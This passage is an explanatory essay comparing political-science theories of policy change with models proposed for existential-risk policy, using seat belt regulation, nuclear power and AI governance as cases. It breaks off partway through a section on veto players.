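# Models of policy change for existential risk, and how they compare with general theories of policy making

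## What a model of policy change has to explain

A policy change model explains why governments start doing something different, including what sets off the change, who decides on it, what blocks it, and where effort can affect it. Political scientists have built such models since the 1950s, mostly from problems that governments could observe, respond to, and then observe again. People who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) have since proposed their own models. Many of them suspect that nobody will be able to observe the worst harms before having to respond.

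### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its academic form in *Existential Risks*. The paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severe the outcome is, and reserves the term "existential risk" for those that are both global and terminal. Besides death, Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes for a single person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The equivalent for humanity might be a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm that humanity might survive and recover from.

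Congress instead limited existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction, so the permanent tyranny falls outside its definition. That definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 and is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Researchers also disagree about what counts as extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that some would call humanity extinct once its population fell below a threshold such as 5,000. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions of existential catastrophe, which differ, for example, on whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

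The definition does not affect most of the politics. Stricter laboratory safety guards against a pandemic that kills millions as well as one that kills everybody, and officials can support it just to prevent the smaller pandemic. The definition starts to matter when an advocate asks for something so burdensome that only the additional harm of extinction would justify it.

### What counts as a change

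Policy is hard to measure. Cairney (2020), in *Policy concepts in 1000 words*, concedes that nobody is quite sure how to define it, and instead lists the instruments governments use, such as spending, taxes, regulations, voluntary agreements with industry, research grants, and new offices inside departments. A government can change one of these without changing the rest, and its policies can conflict, as when it restricts smoking but subsidizes tobacco growers. A decision that seems major to policymakers may also change very little for the people it is meant to affect.

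When comparing models, it helps to separate three events: a topic reaches the agenda, a government adopts a law, and somebody enforces the law. The agenda is the short list of problems that decision makers are paying serious attention to at a given time. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon for this use of the term. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats adoption as a separate step because many issues reach the agenda but never become policy. It also treats implementation as separate because governments often adopt policies that fall short in practice.

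Catastrophic risk got onto the agenda of Congress, which passed the 2022 Act. The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security until December 2023 to send a first report to Congress. In 2024, RAND published the assessment that the department had commissioned for this purpose. The Act mostly orders assessment, planning and an exercise to test the plans. An advocate could fairly count it as a success in both agenda setting and adoption, and still not know whether it has made anybody safer.

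### An everyday case: seat belts

Many safety rules have a similar history. People get hurt, others complain, and a government makes a rule, then corrects it when it works badly. American seat belt rules followed this pattern, with much more correction than planned.

The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) starts its account with public concern about accidents and Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry's safety record. Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, and the new federal safety agency required lap and shoulder belts in all new passenger cars. Most drivers ignored the belts, and the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) puts belt use in the early 1970s at 12 to 15 percent.

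So from August 1973 the agency required any new car without automatic protection to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in front had buckled up. By some reports, belt use rose to about 60 percent. Some motorists learned to disable the device, and others wrote to Congress. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress got more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre," President Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor in autumn 1973.

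Those letters are a sign of salience, which means how much an issue is on people's minds without prompting. People wrote about cars that would not start, even though a pollster in 1973 could surely have found a majority in favor of fewer road deaths. In 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring interlocks and capped the warning buzzer at eight seconds, a limit for which the Transportation Research Board later found no scientific basis.

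The interlock had turned out to be outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Joe Overton of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, developed the idea for donors who wondered why they should fund an organization with no power to change anything. He argued that politicians can pass laws only within a narrow set of ideas, so it is worth working to change which ideas those are. In the early 1980s, even a fine for not wearing a seat belt was close to the edge of the window. When David Hollister, a Michigan state representative, proposed one, people sent him hate mail comparing him to Hitler.

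A veto point is a stage or office where someone can stop a proposed change, and crash protection faced several. The agency ordered automatic protection in 1977. The Reagan administration rescinded the order, insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the insurers. In response, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a rule in 1984 requiring carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts unless, by 1989, two-thirds of the population lived under state belt laws that met federal standards. Carmakers much preferred the laws and lobbied state legislators hard to pass them. At least eight states refused, and others passed laws that didn't meet the standards, so Americans ended up with both air bags and belt laws.

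The political scientist George Tsebelis based a general theory on obstacles of this kind. According to *Veto Players*, policy tends to stay the same when many people or bodies have to agree to a change and they want different things. Going state by state reduced this problem for seat belts, because a refusal in New Hampshire did not stop New York from acting.

Observed seat belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to about 75 percent in the early 2000s. The Transportation Research Board attributes this largely to the state laws and well-publicized enforcement. By 2020, according to Roos, the national figure was above 90 percent. Federal officials estimated that belts saved about 147,000 lives between 1975 and 2001, and that each further percentage point of use would save another 250 a year. They could make these estimates because crashes kept happening. Policymakers also had a record of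 each rule that failed, and time to try a better one.

### What might upset the sequence

No existential catastrophe has ever happened to humanity, so nobody can count cases in the way the safety agency counted crashes. This could distort judgment because people tend to estimate how likely an event is from how often it has happened before (Nathan and Hyams, 2021, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*), and that method always gives the end of humanity a probability of zero.

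If a rule against extinction fails completely, there is also nobody left to correct it. This loss of learning is central to the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's case for precaution. The seat belt rules, by contrast, were wrong or weak for most of two decades, and many people died as a result, but the country could still fix them. Governments may still learn a good deal about extinction risks from smaller disasters and near misses, but how much they do learn is an empirical question.

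In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people with roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants and people from companies and civil society groups. Several thought that better arrangements would come only after a disaster of some size. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 arrived, one senior adviser talking about pandemics predicted that something would happen, that the need to prepare would then be obvious, and that "after that, it's too late." The sample is small and grew out of the researchers' own contacts, and they do not claim that it represents policymakers in general.

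The benefits of preventing an existential catastrophe are also spread more widely than those of wearing a seat belt, which mainly protects the driver. They go to the whole world, and mostly to people not yet born, who cannot lobby Congress. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge argues that political systems often give policymakers too little incentive to think about long-term issues, especially where vested interests are involved. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees gave a more forgiving explanation, that lawmakers are like "single parents with three jobs" and have little time for anything but the next thing. The obstacle is smaller when a risk is large and near, because people alive today then have ample selfish reasons to want it reduced.

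People often disagree about whether a risk is large and near. Researchers can say with some confidence that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of fatal injury in a car crash by about 45 percent, but Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 percent. With a range that wide, politicians can cite a respectable estimate whether they want to do nothing or a great deal.

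Finally, several states may have to act together, and then one refusal can matter far more than New Hampshire's did. The director of a nongovernmental organization told Nathan and Hyams that regulations in one place might encourage businesses to go elsewhere.

The strength of these features varies a lot from risk to risk, as the assessment by Willis and colleagues makes clear.

| Risk | Evidence, as of 2024 | Likelihood | Ways to prevent it |
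|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Geological record of past impacts, plus observation of near-Earth objects | Impact with global devastation about every 10 million years | Early detection, then deflection by experimental methods |
| Nuclear war | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 percent | Lower international tensions, fewer and less powerful weapons |
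| Engineered pandemic | Little evidence, though strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase | Little basis for an estimate | Less unsafe laboratory work and less misuse of technology |
| AI catastrophe | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Safe and secure systems, or a pause until safety protocols exist |

A model of policy change that fits asteroid defense may fit AI badly. Asteroids are the easy case politically, because scientists know roughly how often the large ones arrive, and one country with a good space program could in principle protect everybody. Reducing nuclear arsenals takes agreement between rivals, but the rivals have at least seen what the weapons do. Natural pandemics give governments some experience that applies to engineered ones. With AI, experts disagree even about what form a catastrophe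 would take. Willis and colleagues listed measures for response and recovery under each of the other hazards, but for AI they marked the category not applicable because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

### Four questions and the rival answers

Four questions make the models comparable. What starts a change? Who decides? What blocks it? Where does an advocate's effort do most?

For seat belts, road deaths and a campaigning book started the change. An agency, Congress, the Supreme Court and the state legislatures each decided parts of it. Drivers' irritation blocked the interlock, and objections to government interference blocked some of the state laws. Effort probably made the most difference in the state legislatures and in enforcement. Where effort helps most is a separate question from what starts a change, because advocates may not be able to use the cause. Crashes put car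 safety on the agenda, for example, but advocates for safer cars would not have tried to cause more of them.

Political science offers two broad families of answers:

- Accounts based on attention and timing, in which policy moves when officials suddenly attend to a problem for which somebody has a proposal ready, as in Kingdon's "policy windows."
- Accounts based on interests, coalitions and institutions, in which policy moves when the balance of power shifts between organized groups, within rules that make some changes much harder than others.

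People concerned with existential risk have put forward five more:

- Expert-led precaution, in which specialists identify a danger and governments act on their advice before the public demands it.
- Preparation for a crisis, in which reformers work out their proposals in quiet times so that politicians can adopt them after a shock.
- Direct persuasion, in which advocates brief the fairly small number of people who make the decisions.
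- Electoral pressure and mass movements, in which politicians act because enough voters or protesters care strongly about the issue.
- Securitization, in which leaders come to accept the risk as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

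## Standard accounts based on attention and timing

Officials can attend to only a few things at a time. Political scientists first took this to mean that policy changes in small steps, a view called incrementalism. Two later theories, John Kingdon's multiple streams framework and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory, start from the same limit but explain why policy sometimes changes sharply.

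### Incrementalism

In a 1959 article on "muddling through," the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, rather than surveying every option and choosing the best. They settle on one that enough people can accept, and adjust again later. Other scholars applied the idea to budgets, where each agency starts from last year's amount and expects a fair share of any increase.

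*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) lists the reasons incrementalists gave for changing policy in small steps: small mistakes are fairly easy to reverse, participants know roughly what to expect from each other, and American institutions overlap so much that people have to compromise.

An advocate who accepts this account should work inside the routine, asking for slightly more in each budget or each revision of a rule. Small increases can add up, since an office's funding doubles in about 14 years if it grows by 5 percent a year. But the argument from reversible mistakes fails for existential risk, because nobody can reverse an existential catastrophe.

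Incrementalism also has trouble explaining large policy changes. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones give the example of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, which Congress created in 1965 without building up to it in small steps.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon based his framework on 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently, and called them three streams. Major change becomes possible when somebody joins them.

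The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to do something about. Many bad conditions never enter it, because people have to find a condition intolerable and also think that government can and should act on it. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints about existing programs, and focusing events, which are sudden and visible harms. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later studied how these events affect policy. How people frame a problem affects the remedy. If disabled people's access to buses is seen as a transport problem, a city can buy some special vans, but if it is seen as a civil rights problem, the city may have to rebuild its subway stations.

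In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks circulate, criticize and revise proposals, often for years before any politician is interested. Most proposals are abandoned at this stage, and those that remain tend to be technically workable, affordable, and compatible with the values of the people who would have to approve them.

The politics stream consists of the public mood, campaigns by organized groups, and changes in government personnel. An election can make a proposal viable overnight even though neither the proposal nor the problem has changed.

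A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or when politics shift. Politicians look for solutions after a disaster, but the winners of an election often arrive with solutions and look for problems to attach them to. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law expires. For example, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization bill.

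Policy windows usually close quickly, because attention moves elsewhere, a sympathetic official leaves, or politicians pass something weak and feel they have dealt with the matter. A failed attempt at change can also close a window. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) gives the example of Bill Clinton, who made health care reform a priority in his 1992 campaign but lost the opportunity when his administration's bill failed.

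The policy entrepreneur is the person who joins the streams. An entrepreneur does much of this work before the window opens, by drafting a proposal, finding out who objects to it, and getting to know the officials who might adopt it. Once it opens, the entrepreneur has to persuade those officials that the proposal addresses the problem they are now worried about.

Facts rarely settle what kind of problem something is, which leaves room for persuasion. Perry and Uuk cite the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, who pointed out that learning how AIDS spreads does not tell anyone whether to treat it as a health, educational, political or moral issue. They also describe tactics that policy entrepreneurs use on busy officials. One is to frame an option as a loss compared with the status quo, which can push loss-averse officials toward more extreme choices. Another is to split a risky proposal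 into a series of smaller agreements. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press coverage when they warned about "armed quadcopters," but much more after they renamed the weapons "slaughterbots" and released a short film.

In Kingdon's framework, the decision makers are officials with formal authority and very little time, and the usual obstacle to policy change is a missing stream. The framework's advice to advocates resembles the economist Milton Friedman's argument for having ideas ready when a crisis comes, although Kingdon's policy windows can open without a crisis.

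### Policy monopolies and how they break

Kingdon's framework follows a single proposal, while punctuated equilibrium theory tries to explain why whole policy areas stay the same for decades and then change quickly. The name comes from a theory in evolutionary biology that species stay stable for long periods and then change in bursts.

A government can handle thousands of issues at once because it delegates most of them to specialists, but presidents and party leaders can handle only a few. True, Jones and Baumgartner explain in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* that this often leaves an issue with a policy monopoly, a small set of institutions that controls the issue and benefits from a favorable public image of its work. Outsiders have little reason to interfere as long as they accept that image.

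*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) uses civilian nuclear power as a main example. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Most Americans associated the technology with progress and cheap electricity. From the late 1960s, critics drew attention to safety and the environment, and took their objections to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

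The critics changed both the image of nuclear power and the venue, meaning the institution that makes the decision. Each change helps the other, because bad publicity gives a new committee a reason to hold hearings, and the hearings produce more bad publicity. Insurance companies also changed venue in the seat belt dispute. After losing inside the executive branch, they won at the Supreme Court.

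An advocate facing a policy monopoly should therefore look for another body that has some authority over the issue and sees it differently. Anyone can use this strategy, including an industry trying to escape a strict regulator.

### A threshold model

Jones and Baumgartner later generalized the theory and tested the new version by computer simulation. In each period the government receives a signal, information about how much policy needs to change. Friction, C, is the difficulty of getting a decision through institutions. The simulation leaves out the separate difficulty of noticing a problem. Signals that get no response accumulate.

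A simplified version needs only two rules. Let pressure, P, be this year's signal plus whatever earlier years left unanswered.

- If P is no greater than C, policy stays the same and P carries over to the next year.
- If P is greater than C, policy changes by the amount P, and the pressure returns to zero.

Suppose that a problem produces one unit of signal a year and that C is 5. Pressure rises from 1 to 5 over the first five years, and policy does not change. In year six pressure reaches 6, which exceeds C, so policy changes by six units at once. A government without friction would have changed policy by one unit every year. Both governments have made the same total change by year six, but the one with friction looks completely unresponsive until then.

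The simulation also allows a partial response below the threshold. If officials answer 40 percent of each signal immediately, only 0.6 units a year accumulate, and the large change comes in year eight. Small concessions therefore delay the large change, which is one reason an advocate might hesitate to accept them.

If a risk produces no signal before the catastrophe, pressure stays at zero every year and never exceeds C. The catastrophe itself produces an enormous signal, but by then there may be no government to respond to it. Reducing friction does not help, because pressure of zero is below any positive threshold.

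| Signal per year | Friction (C) | Share answered at once | First large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None | Year 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 percent | Year 8 |
| 0 | 5 | None | Never before the catastrophe |
| 0 | 1 | None | Never before the catastrophe |
| 0.2 | 5 | None | Year 26 |
| 0.4 | 5 | None | Year 13 |
| 0.2 | 3 | None | Year 16 |

A complete absence of signals is an extreme case. Signals in this model are information, which can arrive without anyone being harmed. For example, astronomers track asteroids that have not hit anything, and laboratories report accidents that infected nobody. The last three rows of the table show the effect of a weak signal. If the catastrophe is due in year 20, a signal of 0.2 with a friction of 5 produces a response six years too late. Doubling the signal brings the response forward to year 13, while lowering friction to 3 brings it forward to year 16.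 So an advocate can try to produce better evidence or make it easier for government to act on weak evidence, though the second approach works only if some evidence already exists.

Existential risk raises two further difficulties in this model. One is that signals can be negative. In the full simulation, reassuring news cancels some of the accumulated pressure, so the pressure can fade without any policy change. People may read each quiet year as reassurance, even when the danger would give no warning before the catastrophe.

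The other is that officials may give a signal almost no weight. Jones and Baumgartner argue that information is abundant in politics but attention is scarce. Plenty of information indicated that something was wrong in the Abu Ghraib prison before newspapers published the photographs of prisoner abuse, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant. Experts could likewise publish many papers on extinction without adding much to P.

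### The evidence from budgets

Budgets are useful for testing these theories because governments record them in numbers every year. If each year's budget is last year's plus many small independent adjustments, the changes should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. On a bell curve, a change five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million cases.

Jones and Baumgartner collected the annual percentage changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The typical program grew by about 4 percent a year. The changes had a fat-tailed distribution, with far more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve and fewer in between. Other researchers had found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

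In 2009, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues extended the comparison to several Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. They found fat tails in both presidential and parliamentary systems, and in both local and national government, although local budgets jumped less. They also argued that the changes follow a power law, a specific mathematical curve on which very large changes are much more common than on a bell curve.

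The power law is the weaker part of the finding. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), summarized in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, caution against the common method of identifying power laws by plotting data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. Two of the three had worked on the 2009 study. Their caution doesn't undermine the evidence for fat tails, since many distributions other than power laws also have them.

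Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) compared several stages of policy making in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that friction increases later in the policy cycle. Getting a topic discussed is easier than getting funding or passing a law. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, friction also produces fat tails. They fed a million random signals into their model and measured kurtosis, which shows how much a distribution depends on extreme cases. The signals had a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a bell curve. With a C of 3 and 40 percent of each blocked signal getting through, the resulting policy changes had a kurtosis of 371.

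It is harder to show that attention is responsible. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner combined five indicators of a problem. When they weighted the indicators equally, the kurtosis was 2.94, close to that of a bell curve. When they gave one indicator 80 percent of the weight, as a distracted official might, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. They infer that events in the world cannot explain the fat tails, because many different events should average out. But events average out only if they are not too extreme, and wars and pandemics may be. Theories of legislatures also predict long stability followed by jumps, without referring to attention, because nothing can pass until the views of a few pivotal legislators change enough. The budget data are strong evidence against pure incrementalism, but much weaker evidence about whether attention or institutions explain the pattern.

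### Can anyone predict a window?

Kingdon's framework has been harder to test because there is no annual data on policy windows. After a law passes, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favorable mood that came before it. If a bill fails, the researcher can conclude that the window was closed or that the policy entrepreneur was not skillful enough. Used this way, the framework fits every outcome, so it can't help an advocate judge whether next spring is a good time to push for a policy.

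A large research literature has not solved this problem. In a 2016 meta-review, Michael Jones, Holly Peterson and colleagues found 311 English-language journal articles that had applied the framework between 2000 and 2013, covering 65 countries and 22 policy areas. Most were qualitative case studies, and many used Kingdon's concepts loosely or left some out, so their results are hard to compare or combine. The review shows that researchers widely find the framework useful for describing how a policy came about, but not that they could have used it to predict the policy.

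Defenders reply that Kingdon gave chance a large role and never offered to forecast dates. That is fair, but it also means the framework can never be shown to be wrong. A better reply is to make the framework more specific. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer did this by separating the window for getting onto the agenda from the later window for getting a decision, and by proposing hypotheses that researchers could check before the outcome is known. In work along these lines, a problem is more likely to open a window if it threatens politicians' chances of reelection. If that is right, the risk of a catastrophe that would probably fall after the next election is less likely to open one.

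Advocates can also plan around windows that open on a schedule, such as annual bills. Punctuated equilibrium theory makes a testable prediction about the overall pattern of policy changes, though not about their dates. Similarly, an estimate of how often large earthquakes hit a region is enough to justify a building code, even if seismologists don't know when the next one will come.

### Applications to existential risk and AI

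People concerned with existential risk adopted Kingdon's framework early. In a January 2016 blog post, *Where should existential risk policy entrepreneurs intervene?*, Muessig (2016) used the three streams to work out what each risk lacked. Muessig thought that AI risk was widely recognized as a problem but had no solution, that many environmental issues had both a problem and a solution but were stuck in the politics stream, and that most other existential risks had too little media attention and lobbying. Muessig suggested local organizing, through meetups, educational events and demonstrations, to broaden a base of supporters who were then mainly "math/science nerds and techno-libertarians." The diagnoses are brief and dated, but the method is sensible because advocates waste effort if they write another proposal when the missing element is political support.

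Perry and Uuk discussed AI risk in much more detail. They observed that researchers had proposed many policies for reducing the risk, from research funding to global surveillance, but had said little about how a government would adopt them or how they might change during and after adoption. For example, a legislature might alter a surveillance system meant to prevent dangerous AI, and officials might later use it for something else. Perry and Uuk therefore called for a new field of research on "AI policymaking strategy."

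Their central argument is that if some dangers, such as an arms race, need state action, and states act only when a window opens, then preventing those dangers depends on how many windows open in time. They do not estimate that number. As an illustration, if a suitable window has a 10 percent chance of opening each year, the chance of getting at least one is about 65 percent over a decade and 41 percent over five years. On those odds, someone who expects dangerous AI within five years would probably not get a window in time, however good their proposal.

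Advocates also need access to officials, which Perry and Uuk suggest earning through work on nearer-term AI issues. People who become trusted on those issues could later raise existential risk, and in the meantime could help stop policies that would make it worse. Building that trust takes time, which is a serious drawback if policy windows are few.

They also argue that the type of policy affects who takes part in the debate. A basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI would move money between large groups, so it would probably become a national controversy. Safety standards would mostly interest regulators, experts and companies. They expected few members of the public to organize around AI risk, because it seemed remote, abstract and uncertain. A small group of advocates can more easily influence an issue that gets little public attention, but companies with more money and better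 access can influence it too.

The essay departs from Kingdon in two places. Perry and Uuk write that an issue needs a focusing event before the public or specialist communities will discuss it, whereas Kingdon thought that statistics or complaints could sometimes be enough. The second difference is that nobody was hurt in their example of a focusing event, the AI system AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which drew particular attention in China. They call it a "Sputnik moment" and worry that if advocates ignore events like this, others will frame them in ways that encourage an arms race. People who want to build more powerful AI faster can also use a policy window to promote their proposals.

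The essay lists questions more than it tests the framework, and Perry and Uuk say that they left out both punctuated equilibrium theory and international governance. Leaving out international governance matters a lot for AI. If two rival governments must both act, and each independently has a window open one year in five, both windows will be open together only one year in 25. The odds are better when a single event gets the attention of many governments at once, as the release of ChatGPT did in November 2022.

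## Standard accounts based on interests, coalitions and institutions

Officials may pay attention to a problem and still do nothing. People who would lose from a change can organize against it, and anyone whose approval is legally required can block it. Another family of theories therefore looks at who gains and loses from a policy, who works together, and who can block it.

### Why small groups beat large ones

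The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did not contribute, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. This free-rider problem gets worse as the group grows.

Suppose a safety rule would be worth $50 to each of a million people and would cost five companies $2 million each. Its total benefit would be five times its total cost. A campaign for or against the rule costs $100,000, so the public could fund one for 10 cents per person. But anyone who paid for it alone would spend $100,000 to gain $50. Any one of the companies could pay for the opposing campaign by itself and, if it worked, come out $1.9 million ahead.

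Melnick, a political scientist, describes clean air as a classic case. Each citizen gains a little from it, while the costs fall heavily on fairly few companies. Congress still passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, so campaigners can sometimes overcome the handicap Olson described. One way is to offer members benefits that non-members don't get, such as cheap insurance. Another is to find a member who gains enough to pay for everyone.

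Each person can have a large stake in reducing existential risk. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a measure that cut everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand would be worth about $10,000 to each American. People would still have a reason to free ride, because one person's donation hardly affects whether the measure passes. Countries can also free ride on each other, although a large country might pay for asteroid defense alone because the safety of its own citizens is worth the price.

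### Who pays and who benefits

In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to study government agencies and test theories of "capture," in which regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. In the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (Wilson, 1980), he developed a theory of how policies distribute both costs and benefits. The examples below come from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

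| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Dispersed costs** | Client politics (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

In client politics, a small group benefits from a policy and lobbies for it, while the burden is spread so widely that few people notice it. In entrepreneurial politics, the burden falls on a small group and the benefits are spread widely, so a proposal usually needs someone to speak for beneficiaries who have not organized, as Ralph Nader did for car safety.

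Measures against existential risk can fall into any of the four cells. This is a rough placement by their most obvious costs and benefits:

| Measure | Who mainly pays | Who mainly gains | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping land-based nuclear missiles | Contractors and towns near bases | Everyone at risk | Entrepreneurial |
| Stricter rules for research on dangerous pathogens | Laboratories | Everyone at risk | Entrepreneurial |
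| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | DNA synthesis companies | Everyone at risk | Entrepreneurial |
| Limits on training the most powerful AI | A few developers and their suppliers | Everyone at risk | Entrepreneurial |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | Developers | Insurers, and people who suffer losses | Interest group |
| Vaccine stockpiles | Taxpayers | Manufacturers, and everyone at risk | Client |
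| Asteroid surveys | Taxpayers | Everyone at risk | Majoritarian |

Most policies to reduce existential risk are entrepreneurial, meaning that their costs are concentrated and their benefits are dispersed. They restrict the fairly small number of organizations that build the weapons, handle the pathogens or train the AI models. AI companies can oppose these restrictions in the usual ways, including by spending on elections. Asteroid defense has no such opponents because no organization produces the hazard. Measures that spend public money also tend to have dispersed costs, and contractors may lobby for them.

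Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classified changes in policy. Adopting a laboratory safety rule is entrepreneurial politics, but repealing it would be client politics, because the laboratories would gain and everyone else would bear a little more risk. Repeal could therefore be easier for the laboratories than adoption was for the rule's advocates.

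Wansley (2015) proposes to "fight fire with fire" by finding a powerful private interest that would gain from the regulation. Insurers played this role in the dispute over air bags, and DuPont came to support the ozone treaty when it expected to sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. For AI, the ally might be an insurer or a company that tests models. However, insurers would care mostly about disasters with survivors who could file claims, so they might support good rules against moderate accidents but have no commercial interest in preventing extinction.

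### Coalitions held together by beliefs

Many people in politics have no money at stake. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain long disputes in which beliefs matter as well as interests. Sabatier and Christopher Weible set out a version of it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007).

The framework looks at a policy subsystem, which consists of the people who regularly try to influence one issue in one place, such as water policy in California. They include officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. Those who share important beliefs and coordinate to some degree form an advocacy coalition, and a subsystem usually has between two and five. The framework sorts beliefs into three levels:

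- Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty, equality, and the role of government. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem. They include views on how serious a problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and how far government should intervene. They are also very hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one program or the severity of a problem in one place. Evidence changes these most easily.

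People around Lake Tahoe disagreed about whether to develop or preserve the land but might have agreed to limit building on steep slopes where erosion was severe. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction might agree on which AI systems a developer should have to report to the government.

Agreement is harder because of what Sabatier calls the "devil shift," the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. People remember defeats more than victories, and they filter out information that doesn't fit their beliefs. The devil shift also partly answers Olson, since people who exaggerate the enemy's power see more reason to work with allies. Allies who already trust each other can also coordinate with little effort, sometimes just by watching what the others do and complementing it. Sabatier acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had tested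 these explanations.

Major change can happen in four ways. The first is an event outside the subsystem, such as the 1979 Iranian revolution, which affected American car pollution policy through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. The second is an event inside the subsystem, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill. An internal disaster especially damages the dominant coalition because it casts doubt on that coalition's policies. Either kind of event can shift resources to a rival coalition, but does not guarantee major change.

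The third is learning from experience and evidence, which may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. The fourth is a negotiated agreement, which requires every side to find the current situation unacceptable. Negotiation works better when much of the disagreement is about facts and when the losers cannot easily take the matter elsewhere.

An advocate who accepts this account should build a coalition that can last a decade or more, get allies into positions of authority, and be ready to use a shock. That advice is hard to follow if dangerous AI is only a few years away. The four paths also work less well for existential risk. The catastrophe cannot discredit the dominant coalition in time, and the evidence may be too weak for opponents to learn from. A company profiting from AI development has little reason to negotiate, because it finds the current situation acceptable.

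Researchers have applied the framework widely. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications from 2007 to 2014. *Policy Change* (2017), a systematic review of 67 articles from the same years, covers 148 policy processes. It reports that studies often named more than one main path to change, used many of the framework's concepts only rarely, and had problems with the validity of key concepts. *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* (Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues) adds that most studies describe a single case and confirm one or more of the four paths.

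Confirmations of this kind are weak evidence, as they were for Kingdon's framework. If a subsystem has a 20 percent chance of a notable shock each year, it has an 89 percent chance of at least one in a decade, whether or not policy changes. A better test would also include subsystems that had shocks but no policy change.

Other researchers have studied who joins coalitions and why. Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025), in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*, screened 742 articles and analyzed 45 that dealt with coordination. They found that trust and access to resources matter as well as shared beliefs. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, add "material beliefs" to the framework in response to criticism that it neglects self-interest. That addition would be useful for AI, where some people in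 the debate fear extinction, own shares in AI companies, or both.

### Veto players

A coalition can make the more convincing case for a policy and still fail to get it passed. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The United States has three for ordinary laws (the House, the Senate and the president), although Congress can override a presidential veto. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one.

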